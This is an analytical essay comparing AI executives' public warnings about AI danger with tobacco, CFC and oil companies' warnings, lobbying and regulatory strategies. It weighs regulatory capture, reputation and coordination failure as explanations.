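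The rivals' argument was reasonable, since Philip Morris sold about half of all cigarettes in the United States. If no company can advertise freely, most of the leading brand's customers keep buying it out of habit, while a small brand loses its main way of winning new customers. The law also exempted products already on the market in February 2007 from the approval that new products would need. Both the advertising limits and the exemption fit the strategy of raising rivals' costs.

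Philip Morris's own files provide other evidence of capture. In 1996 the company began Project Sunrise, an 11-year plan to restore its reputation. PR Watch's *The Untold Story of How & Why Philip Morris is Pushing for FDA Regulation*, written by a campaigning organisation, says the company also aimed to divide its opponents in public health, and that the proposed rules gave it most of what it wanted.

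McDaniel and Malone searched Philip Morris's internal documents to learn why it supported regulation (*Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, 2005). They found that the company's poor image was hurting its share price, political influence and employee morale. The company hoped that regulation would make it look responsible and improve its position in lawsuits. Its own market research found that 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe (UCSF, *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image*, 2005).

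A 1998 legal paper from Philip Morris shows how regulation could shift responsibility. Adults would still accept the "inherent" risks of smoking, while the government would check that manufacturers added no further risk and keep smokers informed. A company that followed the rules could tell a jury that informing smokers had been the government's job. The tests that Amodei wants could give AI companies the same kind of protection if a model passed them and later caused a disaster.

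But several facts fit the capture explanation poorly. Philip Morris did not write the bill alone. Givel (2005) notes that major health groups supported the same bills in 2004, arguing that they would "protect kids and save lives". The final law required large graphic warnings and ended a ban, won by the industry in 1965, on local advertising rules. It banned many flavourings but not menthol. That helped Lorillard, which made the leading menthol brand, yet Lorillard opposed the law. The rivals' opposition is also ambiguous, because they would have fought either a law that favoured Philip Morris or one that was simply strict.

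Glantz and colleagues write that even a perfect version of the law would have helped Philip Morris, because it was the market leader and regulation tends to preserve the status quo. The same reasoning weakens Karpf's complaint that each of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic. If good and bad rules both help the leading company, the benefit is poor evidence of its motive for supporting them.

The law's terms are better evidence. The health groups and Philip Morris agreed on having a regulator, but they had different reasons to care how strong it was. Under the compromise, the FDA could never ban cigarettes or remove all their nicotine, and it had to consider whether a new rule was technically achievable and whether it would create a black market. Glantz and colleagues expected these conditions to cause years of lawsuits. The documents and the terms together make it likely that Philip Morris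 wanted regulation it could accept, mainly for its reputation and legal position. It probably also welcomed an advantage over rivals as a secondary benefit.

### Advertisements against smoking

Cigarette companies also paid for television campaigns that discouraged young people from smoking. These campaigns were the closest any of the companies came to warning people against a product they were still selling.

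Wakefield, Terry-McElrath and colleagues (2006), in *Effect of televised, tobacco company-funded smoking prevention advertising*, tested whether the campaigns worked. They used television ratings from 75 American media markets to estimate how often the average young person in each market had seen the advertisements. They combined these estimates with school surveys of 103,172 students from 1999 to 2002, and adjusted for other anti-smoking advertising and for differences between students, places and tobacco policies.

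Advertisements aimed at young people had little relation to what students believed or did. The advertisements aimed at parents did worse. Among students in grades 10 and 12 (roughly ages 15 to 18), each additional viewing in the previous four months went with the following changes:

| Outcome | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing smoking as harmful | 0.93 | 0.88 to 0.98 |
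| Approving of smoking | 1.11 | 1.03 to 1.20 |
| Intending to smoke in future | 1.12 | 1.04 to 1.21 |
| Having smoked in the past 30 days | 1.12 | 1.04 to 1.19 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. If 25% of similar students had smoked in the past month (an invented figure), a ratio of 1.12 would raise that to about 27%.

Wakefield and colleagues could not assign the advertisements at random, so other differences between places with more and less exposure may explain part of the result. Their ratings also measured average exposure in a market, not what each student watched. Davis, Farrelly and colleagues followed young people over time in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (2009). Those who remembered the industry campaign "Think. Don't Smoke" became more likely to intend to smoke soon, but not significantly more likely to start. Teenagers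 already curious about smoking may have noticed the advertisements more.

The studies are good evidence that the campaigns did not reduce smoking, and weaker evidence that they increased it. They do not prove that the companies wanted the campaigns to fail, since well-meant campaigns often fail too. HealthDay's *Big Tobacco's Anti-Smoking Ads Boost Teen Smoking* gives more direct evidence of the motive. It reports that Carolyn Levy, who ran Philip Morris's youth programmes, admitted at a trial that they aimed to delay smoking until age 18 rather than prevent it for life. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Big Surprise* reports that young people who saw one of the companies' campaigns felt more favourable towards the industry.

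An AI company could likewise gain goodwill from a warning that changes nobody's behaviour. The cigarette advertisements are evidence that a warning can improve a company's reputation. They aren't evidence that danger helps to sell a product, because nothing in them would make adult customers think cigarettes were better.

### The "smoke-free future"

Philip Morris International, which sells cigarettes outside the United States, separated from the American company in 2008. In 2016 it announced the goal of a smoke-free world, and it now says it wants to stop selling cigarettes. Since 2008 it has spent more than $16 billion on alternatives, such as devices that heat tobacco without burning it.

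In 2020 Philip Morris International set what it called an "aspirational" target of shipping no more than 550 billion cigarettes a year by 2025. Its shipments had already been falling by about 30 billion a year, according to the University of Bath's *Cigarette shipment data casts doubts on tobacco industry claims of transformation*, so meeting the target required little more than continuing that trend. The fall then slowed to 3 or 4 billion a year. Philip Morris International (2026) reported shipping 607.4 billion cigarettes in 2025, 10% above the target, while higher prices raised its revenue from cigarettes and other burned tobacco by 2.5%. Edwards and Hoek (2026), in *PMI’s 2025 results for cigarette shipments debunk ‘smoke-free world’ rhetoric*, argue that the results cast doubt on the company's commitment.

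The decline in cigarette shipments sped up to 5.1% in the first quarter of 2026, and Philip Morris International forecast a decline of about 3% for the year. At 3% a year, its shipments would take about 23 years to halve. In the third quarter, sales of cigarettes and similar products grew by 6.4% and sales of smoke-free products by 4.1%, according to Insider Monkey's *Philip Morris (PM) Passed 40% Smoke-Free Revenue, but Cigarettes Did the Growing*.

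The $16 billion is a large sum, but it is weak evidence of concern for smokers' health. Smoke-free products brought in $16.9 billion of revenue in 2025 alone, or 41.5% of the total. The company kept about 69 cents of each dollar of that revenue as gross profit, compared with about 66 cents for cigarettes, so an executive with no such concern would also have wanted smokers to switch.

Philip Morris International could reply that if it alone stopped selling cigarettes, most of its customers would buy a rival's. That is probably true, and AI leaders use the same reasoning. It explains why the company has not stopped, but not why it set itself such an easy target. Supporting a law that ended all cigarette sales would be better evidence of sincerity, unless the law exempted heated tobacco, because the company already sells about three-quarters of the world's heated tobacco.

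### How far the comparison goes

The tobacco case shows that a company can print warnings, discourage some people from buying and ask for its own regulation without wanting to sell less. Regulatory capture and a wish for a better reputation are therefore both realistic explanations for a company that keeps doing what it warns about. Moral licensing is possible too, but no document can show whether the youth campaigns made anyone at Philip Morris feel freer to sell cigarettes to adults.

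The tobacco case offers little support for the explanation that executives sincerely believe in the danger but fail to coordinate a response. Competition did not prevent the cigarette makers from acting together in 1954, when they needed to defend their product. But this does not show that AI leaders are insincere, because tobacco and AI executives began to warn in very different circumstances. Philip Morris first conceded in 1997 that smoking was addictive "under some definitions", after heavy losses in court and a collapse in public opinion. A year later, it and three other companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years. Legg, Amodei and Altman discussed the danger of AI before they faced any such pressure, and Legg did so before he had a company.

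Tobacco is also an unusually bad example to generalise from. Its files are public because the companies deceived people and lost in court. If the industry had warned honestly, lawyers would have had less reason to open its files, and historians would have had less to write about. Philip Morris shows that a company can warn insincerely, but its case is very little evidence of how often companies do this, or of whether Amodei or Altman is doing it.

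## CFCs: a producer that reversed its position

Philip Morris supported regulation that let it go on selling cigarettes. DuPont, the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), resisted limits on them for more than a decade, but then backed a treaty to impose them and later announced that it would stop making CFCs. Scholars still disagree about why. Their dispute resembles the one over AI leaders, because DuPont hoped to profit from the rules it supported and the danger from CFCs was also real.

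### Twelve years of resistance

CFCs are gases that neither burn nor poison people, which made them useful in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, published the theory that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, break down there and release chlorine, which converts ozone into ordinary oxygen. The reaction does not use up the chlorine, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

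DuPont then had more than half of American capacity to make CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). One of its vice presidents told Congress that the theory was "purely speculative" (Multinational Monitor, 1990). In 1975 newspaper advertisements, DuPont's chairman promised that "we are prepared to stop production of these compounds" if "reputable evidence" showed a health hazard from ozone loss, but he did not say what evidence would count.

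Customers moved away from CFCs before DuPont did. Johnson Wax gave up CFC spray cans in 1975, other brands followed, and in 1978 the US government banned most of the remaining ones. DuPont lost a third of its CFC business, according to Smith (1998). European producers kept selling CFCs for spray cans, and Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American producers lost 20% of the world market because of the ban. A company that considers stopping alone fears this kind of loss.

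American producers were left with too much capacity and could not raise their prices. Smith puts DuPont's after-tax income from CFCs at 1.6% of its CFC sales in the late 1970s and 3% in the early 1980s. CFCs made up only about 2% of the company's total sales.

When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped set up the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which united producers and users to oppose them. The pressure soon eased, as the Reagan administration disliked new regulation and the National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of eventual ozone loss to 2–4%. DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes. Smith puts its earlier spending at $3 million to $4 million a year, but Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005) gives a much larger figure of about $70 million for the second half of the 1970s.

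### From a cap to a phase-out

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joseph Steed and Mac McFarland, calculated that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss, and the company concluded that production should stop growing.

That September, DuPont called for a United Nations agreement to cap CFC emissions worldwide, but not for a ban. It still saw no immediate danger at current levels. It also wrote that substitutes could be ready in about five years if companies had a reason to develop them, but that neither the market nor regulation had provided one.

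The EPA wanted to eliminate CFCs within 10 years, and DuPont preferred 20 or 30. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to halve production by the end of the century, and DuPont supported the agreement.

In February 1988 three US senators reminded DuPont of its old promise. The chairman, Richard Heckert, replied in early March that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". On 15 March an international panel that included McFarland reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%. On 24 March DuPont said it would phase out CFCs completely. It set no date, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

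A DuPont manager later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. But Maxwell and Briscoe found that the vice president for external affairs had warned colleagues that another producer would announce first if DuPont didn't, and had wanted the company to get most of the credit. DuPont was still making CFCs in 1995. It said it had cut production for sale by 75% since 1986, and that governments and customers had asked it to continue.

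### Profit, science or fear of regulation

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont reversed its position mainly because it expected to make more money from substitutes. The company expected them to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of the two most common CFCs. Making the substitutes took difficult chemistry and hundreds of millions of dollars, so few rivals could compete. But no customer would pay that price while CFCs were on sale.

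Suppose, with invented figures, that a company sells 100 units of CFCs at $1 each and keeps 3%, or $3, as profit. A ban halves demand, but the substitute sells for $7 a unit and the company keeps 10%, so it now earns $35. Customers would hardly notice, because a $500 refrigerator that contained $2 worth of CFCs would need $14 worth of the substitute and cost about 2% more.

DuPont's patents on CFCs expired in the 1940s, according to Smith, which undercuts the suggestion by some observers that it gave up CFCs because those patents were running out. Patents on the substitutes are better evidence of a profit motive. Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont patented a way of making the substitute HFC-134a in 1980, and applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the treaty. It also quotes the head of DuPont's CFC division, who saw "a billion-pound market out there" (presumably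 a weight of chemicals, not a sum of money). He said this in 1988, so it shows that DuPont saw a chance to profit from a ban by then, but not that profit had persuaded it two years earlier.

Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, thinks the profit story gets the order of events wrong. His account appears in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011). In 1979 DuPont had reported that substitutes were possible but would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and need ten years of research. It told the EPA the same thing in 1986, having done no research in between. Parson says DuPont and other American producers accepted a mild cap because of the science, then "screamed bloody murder" when the negotiators moved towards a 50% cut. The important technical advances began in early 1988, after governments had agreed to the cut.

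Parson also rejects a popular story that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough and used the treaty to beat its European rivals. He traces it to a 1993 article, apparently one that Maxwell co-wrote, which drew on interviews with executives at ICI, the British producer. In their 1997 paper, though, Maxwell and Briscoe say only that European producers suspected a breakthrough, and they describe DuPont's progress as limited. Their argument doesn't require a secret breakthrough, only that DuPont believed it would do well in a competition that had not yet begun.

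DuPont's research budget fits Parson's account better. Smith reports that the company spent about $5 million on researching substitutes in the mid-1980s, and that research spending as a share of sales stayed below half the company's usual level until 1988. Falkner reports spending of more than $30 million in 1988 and $45 million in 1989. A company that had planned since 1986 to make large profits from substitutes would probably have spent more on them sooner.

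Smith claims that DuPont lobbied between 1986 and 1988 for a stronger treaty, which would support the profit explanation. But her evidence is a remark at a July 1990 congressional hearing about what DuPont had announced "not much more than about a year ago". That date fits the company's position after March 1988 rather than its position during the negotiations.

*Lost in ozone again* (2011) relays a reply to Parson from the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., who argued that the technical problem must have been trivial if the industry went from almost nothing to working substitutes in three years. That may be true in hindsight, but DuPont's executives had to decide in 1986 without knowing how the research would turn out.

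The threat of regulation matters to both explanations. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had sued the EPA and won a settlement that required a decision on American CFC production. NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* says the Reagan administration knew that, without a treaty, American companies alone would lose the right to use CFCs. DuPont was therefore choosing between rules for everyone and rules that would spare its European competitors, as the spray-can ban had.

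Steed, who had helped to calculate the ozone loss, also believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. He had both a scientific and a commercial reason for his recommendation, and he may not have known which influenced him more.

The science best explains the timing of the final decision, because the likely profit on substitutes changed little in the three weeks after Heckert's refusal. This timing does not fully isolate the effect of the science, since the panel's findings also made tougher laws more likely. Profit helps explain why DuPont gave way as readily as it did, and why in 1991 it urged the EPA to speed up the phase-out. Maxwell and Briscoe themselves conclude that the treaty needed political pressure, scientific knowledge and economic incentives together.

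### How the treaty made joining worthwhile

Governments also faced a prisoner's dilemma. CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere, so a country that gave them up would bear all the cost but get only part of the benefit. The economist Scott Barrett has explained how the treaty changed this.

It helped that fewer than half a dozen companies dominated the business. Soon, 13 producers from around the world agreed to test the safety of substitutes together. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, adds that CFC producers were also the best placed to make the substitutes, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one it closed.

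The treaty also banned trade in CFCs, and in products containing them, between members and non-members. An example with invented figures shows how such a ban can work. There are 100 equal countries, and giving up CFCs costs each one $20 million more than it gains from its own cut. Without a trade ban, every country saves $20 million by staying out, whatever the others do. With a ban, each country also loses $1 million for every country it can't trade these goods with. If 30 others have joined, staying out costs a country $30 million in lost trade, while joining costs $20 million plus $69 million in lost trade, so it stays out. If 60 others have joined, staying out costs $60 million and joining costs $59 million, so it joins, and then the remaining countries do too.

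The ban turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Barrett points out that members never had to impose the restrictions. The threat was believable because members did not want CFC production to move to countries outside the treaty.

Poorer countries objected that they had not caused the problem, since industrialised countries used more than 80% of CFCs. The treaty gave them more time, and in 1990 richer countries set up a fund to cover the extra cost of complying. Barrett (2009) reports in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* that the fund had received more than $2.5 billion. He argues that the payments and the trade threat supported each other. The payments meant that a poor country lost nothing by joining, so other countries could fairly threaten to punish it for staying out.

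The treaty has ended 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

### Whether AI developers face the same conditions

The CFC and AI industries are most alike in having few producers. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and their leaders can meet in one room. But people outside any agreement can download an open-weight model, whereas making CFCs required a chemical plant.

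Countries in an AI treaty could refuse to sell countries outside it the advanced chips needed to train frontier models. The Montreal trade ban encouraged countries to join because any country could escape it by signing. American export controls already keep some chips from China, but they are meant to preserve an American lead, and China can't end them by joining a treaty.

The size of the potential gain is a bigger obstacle. A country that stayed outside the Montreal Protocol could hope for some extra sales of a cheap gas, but a government that expects superintelligence to decide who dominates the world may accept almost any loss of trade to build it first. In the invented example, if giving up the technology costs a country $200 million instead of $20 million, it stays out even when all 99 others have joined. Trade restrictions would have to be much harsher to make it join, and Barrett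 warns that severe threats are usually harder to believe.

Help for poorer countries would probably matter less at first, because few could train a frontier model. They might want a guaranteed share of AI's benefits in return for supporting the rules. But a fund of a few billion dollars would not persuade China to join.

DuPont could also offer its customers another gas that did the same job. AI companies have no separate, safe product that does what a frontier model does. The nearest equivalent would be a frontier model that its developer could show to be safe. If a law required such proof, the company with the best safety research would gain, much as DuPont gained from the CFC ban.

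Finally, scientists could measure the damage to the ozone layer while it was still small. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists strong scientific consensus and a tangible harm, skin cancer, among the features that made agreement easier. It adds that the benefits were large enough to justify some influential countries acting alone. AI researchers disagree about the danger of extinction, and no instrument can measure how close the world is to it.

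### Profit from a rule as evidence of motive

DuPont may have wanted the treaty in 1987 because it would make money from it, but it would have been wrong to conclude from this that the company had invented the danger or that the treaty was a bad one. Maxwell and Briscoe recommend that regulators look for such "coalitions of the green and the greedy", a friendlier view of alliances like the one between bootleggers and Baptists.

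When a rule serves both the public and a company, the company's support for it is weak evidence of its motives. Its response to a rule that reduces the danger but hurts the company is a better test, and DuPont faced such a rule in 1990. Some of its planned substitutes, called HCFCs, still damaged the ozone layer, though much less than CFCs. DuPont hoped to meet up to 40% of future demand with them. When environmental groups proposed banning many HCFCs, DuPont told Congress that refrigeration needed them and that even the threat of regulation would discourage research. This argument had some merit, because a shortage of substitutes might have kept customers on CFCs for longer. But DuPont was again asking to delay a rule that threatened its sales. Congress limited HCFCs anyway, and by 1991 the company had accepted regulation of the most harmful ones.

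For 13 years after its 1975 promise, DuPont judged for itself whether the evidence was good enough to make it stop. Smith suggests that a company in this position should publish an objective standard of proof in advance and keep to it. Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to think this was unsafe has no such standard either.

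## Oil companies: climate research, public doubt and a public warning

DuPont could offer its customers another gas, but oil companies had no such substitute for oil, so strict limits on it threatened their whole business. Exxon's scientists forecast global warming accurately while the company cast doubt on it in public. Shell, more like today's AI companies, warned the public in a film and went on investing in oil.

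### What Exxon's scientists knew

In July 1977 James Black, a scientist at Exxon, warned the company's management committee that carbon dioxide could make the Earth hotter than it had been in at least 150,000 years. *Assessing ExxonMobil’s global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) describes this briefing and the research that followed. Ed Garvey, an Exxon researcher, helped measure carbon dioxide in the air and the ocean to learn how much the ocean absorbs. He says the company never tried to steer his team's work, according to Scientific American's *Exxon’s Own Models Predicted Global Warming*.

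Exxon also built climate models, usually with academic partners. A 1982 briefing, marked for company use only, circulated widely among its managers. According to Franta (2018), Exxon predicted that year that carbon dioxide would reach twice its 1800s level by about 2060, which would warm the planet by about 3°C.

To find out how good such forecasts were, Supran and colleagues collected 16 temperature projections from company documents dated 1977 to 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of them and had taken the other four from outside work. The team gave each projection a skill score, which compares its error with the error of simply predicting no change:

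skill = 1 − (error of the projection ÷ error of predicting no change)

If the world warms by 0.20°C per decade, a projection of 0.25°C is wrong by 0.05°C and a prediction of no change is wrong by 0.20°C. The projection therefore has a skill of 75%. A projection of 0.45°C would have a skill of −25%, meaning it is less accurate than a prediction of no change.

The 16 projections had an average skill score of 67%, and the 12 from the company's own models averaged 72%. Academic and government projections from the same era averaged 69%. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen gave Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%. Ten of the 16 company projections matched the later warming within the margin of error. That rose to 12 after the team allowed for differences between the expected and actual levels of carbon dioxide and other causes of warming.

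Nobody knew in 1982 which models would prove right, so these scores do not show how confident Exxon's executives should have been. The comparison with academic models is more useful, and it suggests that Exxon knew about as much as everyone else in the field. ExxonMobil spokesman Todd Spitler similarly told Fortune (2023) that the company's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists and that its research had produced more than 150 papers. He said people who claim that "Exxon Knew" are wrong in their conclusions. But the main accusation concerns what the company told the general public.

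### What the advertisements said

In 2017 Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes, then both at Harvard, published a comparison of 187 documents from Exxon, Mobil and ExxonMobil, the company formed when the other two merged in 1999. The documents included paid, editorial-style advertisements in the New York Times. Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Addendum to ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, then searched for advertisements they had missed.

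They marked each passage that acknowledged or doubted that global warming was real and that people were causing it. A passage could acknowledge this without saying so, for example by assuming that greenhouse gases cause warming. They then labelled each document "acknowledge", "doubt", both, or no position. They counted doubt that warming was real as reasonable in documents from 1990 or earlier, and doubt that people were causing it as reasonable up to 1995, because the UN's climate panel reached those conclusions in those years.

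The percentages below cover only documents that took a position:

| Documents | Number taking a position | Acknowledged human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in peer-reviewed journals | 47 | 83% |
| Internal documents | 20 | 80% |
| Other publications, such as reports and speeches | 35 | 66% |
| Advertisements, 1989–2004, first study | 26 | 12% |
| Advertisements, 1989–2004, after the wider search | 39 | 21% |
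| All advertisements found, 1972–2009 | 61 | 38% |

In the first study, 81% of these advertisements expressed doubt. The share was 72% with the wider search and 51% over the longer period. Advertisements expressed doubt far more often than research papers in every version, but the size of the gap depends on the years covered.

The contrast was weaker on whether warming would be serious. Of the 17 internal documents that took a position on this, six acknowledged serious effects and eight both acknowledged and doubted them. Exxon's scientists were more confident that warming was coming than that it would be a disaster, so the documents are only modest evidence that anyone at the company privately expected a catastrophe.

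ExxonMobil hired Kimberly Neuendorf, a communications professor at Cleveland State University, to review the 2017 study. Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change* reports her objections, including that the people coding the documents knew what the study was meant to test and had already made up their minds. Two years earlier, Oreskes had tweeted, "Did Exxon deliberately mislead the public on climate change? Hello. Of course they did!" This is a weakness in the study. Supran and Oreskes separately coded 36 of the documents and gave 89% the same overall label, but two people with the same bias could easily agree.

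Neuendorf also objected that the study treated Exxon and Mobil as one company. The internal documents came from Exxon, while the advertisements before the merger were mostly Mobil's, so the study partly compared one company's private views with another's public ones. In *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, Supran and Oreskes (2020) respond by citing a 1983 Mobil report, which warned that the sea could rise by 15 to 20 feet if some estimates were correct, and that public concern might lead to "restrictions on fossil fuel". They also cite a 2000 advertisement in which the merged company claimed that climate models were "not yet capable of predicting Earth's global climate", although its own scientists had been using such models for almost two decades.

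Both sides had interests in the dispute. ExxonMobil paid for Neuendorf's review, and the Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the 2017 study. In *Understanding the #ExxonKnew controversy* (2021), ExxonMobil accuses Rockefeller charities of financing a campaign against the company. But the advertisements are public, so anyone can check their content.

The documents show what the company's scientists told their managers, but the managers may not have believed it. Garvey said that Exxon's scientists did good work but the board was "not listening". Lee Raymond, who ran the company from 1993 to 2005, may have known that his scientists were right or persuaded himself that they were wrong. For the same reason, Evan Hubinger's fear of AI is only indirect evidence of what Dario Amodei believes.

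### The lawsuits

In 2019, a New York judge cleared ExxonMobil of misleading investors about climate risk. Inside Climate News' *Judge Clears Exxon in Investor Fraud Case Over Climate Risk Disclosure* reports that the case covered only about five years of statements to investors. Most of the other suits concern marketing and public relations going back decades.

On 5 October 2026 the US Supreme Court heard an attempt by the oil companies ExxonMobil and Suncor to end a lawsuit by the city and county of Boulder, Colorado. The ruling could decide whether more than two dozen similar suits go ahead, according to Kusnetz (2026) in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*. The companies say that allowing the case would let juries make energy policy, according to Law360's *Oil Cos. Insist High Court Must End Colo. Climate Suit*. After the hearing, Ford (2026) considered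 the outcome open in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*.

The justices are deciding whether the suit can continue, not whether the companies deceived anyone. If it continues, Boulder's lawyers can demand more internal documents, which might show what the executives thought.

### Shell's film

*The Greenhouse Effect* (Jacobs, Griffiths and colleagues, 1988) presented the results of a confidential study that Shell had completed in 1986. Shell's researchers calculated that the company's oil, gas and coal had produced 4% of the world's carbon emissions in 1984, according to Scientific American's *Shell Grappled with Climate Change 20 Years Ago, Documents Show*. Franta adds that the researchers thought carbon dioxide levels could double earlier than Exxon had predicted.

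In 1991 Shell also warned the public, releasing *Climate of Concern*, a 28-minute film meant especially for schools and universities. It described floods, famine and islands disappearing under the sea. The narrator asked who would take care of "such greenhouse refugees", as The Correspondent reported when the film resurfaced in 2017. The film acknowledged that computer models gave different results, but said that a "uniquely broad consensus of scientists" supported the warning. In a passage quoted by GOOD, it also expressed hope that the threat might lead to "a new era of technical and economic cooperation".

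Shell later invested heavily in highly polluting oil reserves and helped lobby against climate action, according to a Guardian report summarised by the Society of Environmental Journalists. Shell belonged to the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that campaigned against binding limits on emissions, until 1998.

The film's makers most likely believed its warning. Hype can't explain the film, because pictures of flooded islands don't increase demand for petrol. Regulatory capture is a little more plausible, since Shell also sold natural gas, which produces less carbon dioxide than coal and could gain from climate rules. But a classroom film would have been an odd way to get such rules.

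But the film threatened no sales and committed Shell to nothing, so even if it was sincere, it was weak evidence of what the company would do. Shell's conduct when cooperation became a real possibility was more informative. As governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set binding limits on greenhouse gases for industrialised countries, Shell still belonged to a group that was fighting those limits.

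A large company can employ both film-makers who want to warn the public and lobbyists who want to stop a treaty, so the Shell case is a reason to compare an AI company's warnings with its lobbying. It is weaker evidence about Amodei or Altman personally, because they give the warnings themselves and have repeated them for years. It would be much harder for a chief executive to disown a warning that millions of people had heard than for Shell to let an educational film be forgotten.

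### BP's change of position

In May 1997 BP's chief executive, John Browne, broke with the rest of the industry in a speech at Stanford University. Browne (1997) argued that the time to consider climate policy was "when the possibility cannot be discounted", without waiting for conclusive proof. In *A fractured future*, Browne (2013) recalled that other chief executives asked whether he had "lost the plot", and that the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main American lobbying group, accused BP of "leaving the church". Some campaigners suspected BP of greenwashing.

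Browne lost some standing among his peers by giving the speech, so it is better evidence of belief than Shell's film. BP's first big promise, to cut emissions from its own operations to 10% below their 1990 level by 2010, is weaker evidence. BP reached that target eight years early "with no net cost to the company", according to an environmental group's press release, *BP Unveils Broad New Initiative To Cut Greenhouse Gases*. Even an executive who didn't care about the climate would have made a cut that cost nothing and won praise. The target also excluded emissions from the oil and gas that BP's customers burned, which were far larger.

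BP's largest investments remained in oil and gas. It merged with the American oil company Amoco in 1998 and bought another, Arco, in 2000, the year it adopted the slogan "Beyond Petroleum". In 2005 it promised to spend $8 billion on alternative energy over ten years, an average of $800 million a year. Its total investment at the time was well over $10 billion a year.

In 2020 BP went much further and promised to cut its oil and gas production by 40% by 2030. It weakened the target to 25% in 2023 and abandoned it in February 2025, when it raised planned spending on oil and gas to about $10 billion a year. By then BP's shares had fallen behind those of rivals that had made smaller changes, and investors wanted higher profits.

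The coordination-failure explanation predicts this kind of retreat, because a company that restrains itself when its rivals don't loses money and investors. But BP might have retreated without any pressure from rivals if it earned less from renewable energy than from oil. The retreat is also weak evidence of whether Browne meant what he said in 1997, because several chief executives ran the company over those years.

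### A carbon tax that nobody expected to pass

ExxonMobil eventually declared its support for a carbon tax, a charge on fossil fuels based on how much carbon dioxide they release. In 2021 Greenpeace UK activists posing as recruiters secretly recorded Keith McCoy, a senior ExxonMobil lobbyist in Washington. Unearthed, Greenpeace's investigations unit, released the recording, in which McCoy said, "Nobody is going to propose a tax on all Americans." He said his cynical side knew this, but the proposal gave the company a talking point. He also said that ExxonMobil had "aggressively" fought some of the science, according to a letter from House Oversight Democrats (2021).

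Michigan Public (2021) reports that ExxonMobil apologised and that its chief executive, Darren Woods, condemned the remarks. McCoy had little reason to repeat the official position to a recruiter, so the recording is more informative than a press release. But he may have exaggerated to seem shrewd, and he was describing his own view of a policy that other people had chosen. Some executives could have sincerely preferred a carbon tax to other climate rules, even if their lobbyist never expected one to pass.

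Supporting a rule is cheap talk if the supporter thinks it will never take effect. Suppose a company would lose *L* if the rule passed, its support raises the chance of passage by *d*, and it gains goodwill worth *g* by giving that support. A company that secretly dislikes the rule will still support it if

*g* > *d* × *L*

A tax might cost an oil company $5 billion, while supporting it earns the company goodwill worth $20 million. If that support raises the chance of passage by only 0.1 percentage points, the expected loss is $5 million, so even a cynical company will support the tax. If the vote is close and support would raise the chance by 5 points, the expected loss is $250 million, and the same company will stay quiet or oppose it. Support also becomes more attractive if it distracts lawmakers from rules that are more likely to pass, which is how HuffPost interpreted ExxonMobil's support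 for a carbon tax.

The same reasoning applies to an AI company's promise to pause if every rival verifiably does so. A company that expects this never to happen risks nothing by making the promise. A sincere leader might make the same promise, even with little hope, so the promise alone doesn't show whether a company is sincere. Work that makes an agreement more likely is better evidence, such as paying for research on verification or letting in inspectors before rivals do.

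### Whether someone else would have sold the oil

An oil company that stopped drilling could expect others to replace much of its production. If Shell had closed in 1984 and its rivals had replaced three-quarters of its sales (a figure invented for illustration), world carbon emissions would have fallen by only 1%. The excuse that others would produce the oil anyway was therefore largely accurate for a single company, though the 1% reduction would still have been real.

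Oil companies also argued that other countries would not show the same restraint. In 1996 a Mobil advertisement warned that if developed nations cut emissions alone, their industries would move to countries "with less stringent controls". On its own, this was an argument for a treaty that included more countries, but the advertisement also suggested that rapid international action might not be "needed or even desirable". Supran and Oreskes (2021), in *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications*, found that ExxonMobil's public statements also emphasised consumers' demand for energy, which makes continued production look like a response to other people's choices.

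Lee Raymond's conduct in 1997 is stronger evidence against coordination failure at Exxon. As governments were completing the Kyoto Protocol, he gave a speech in China questioning the need to cut emissions. He said waiting 20 years to cut them would probably make no difference to temperatures in the middle of the 21st century. The treaty set no limits for China, so American companies had a fair complaint about competition, but a leader held back only by that competition would have urged China to accept limits too.

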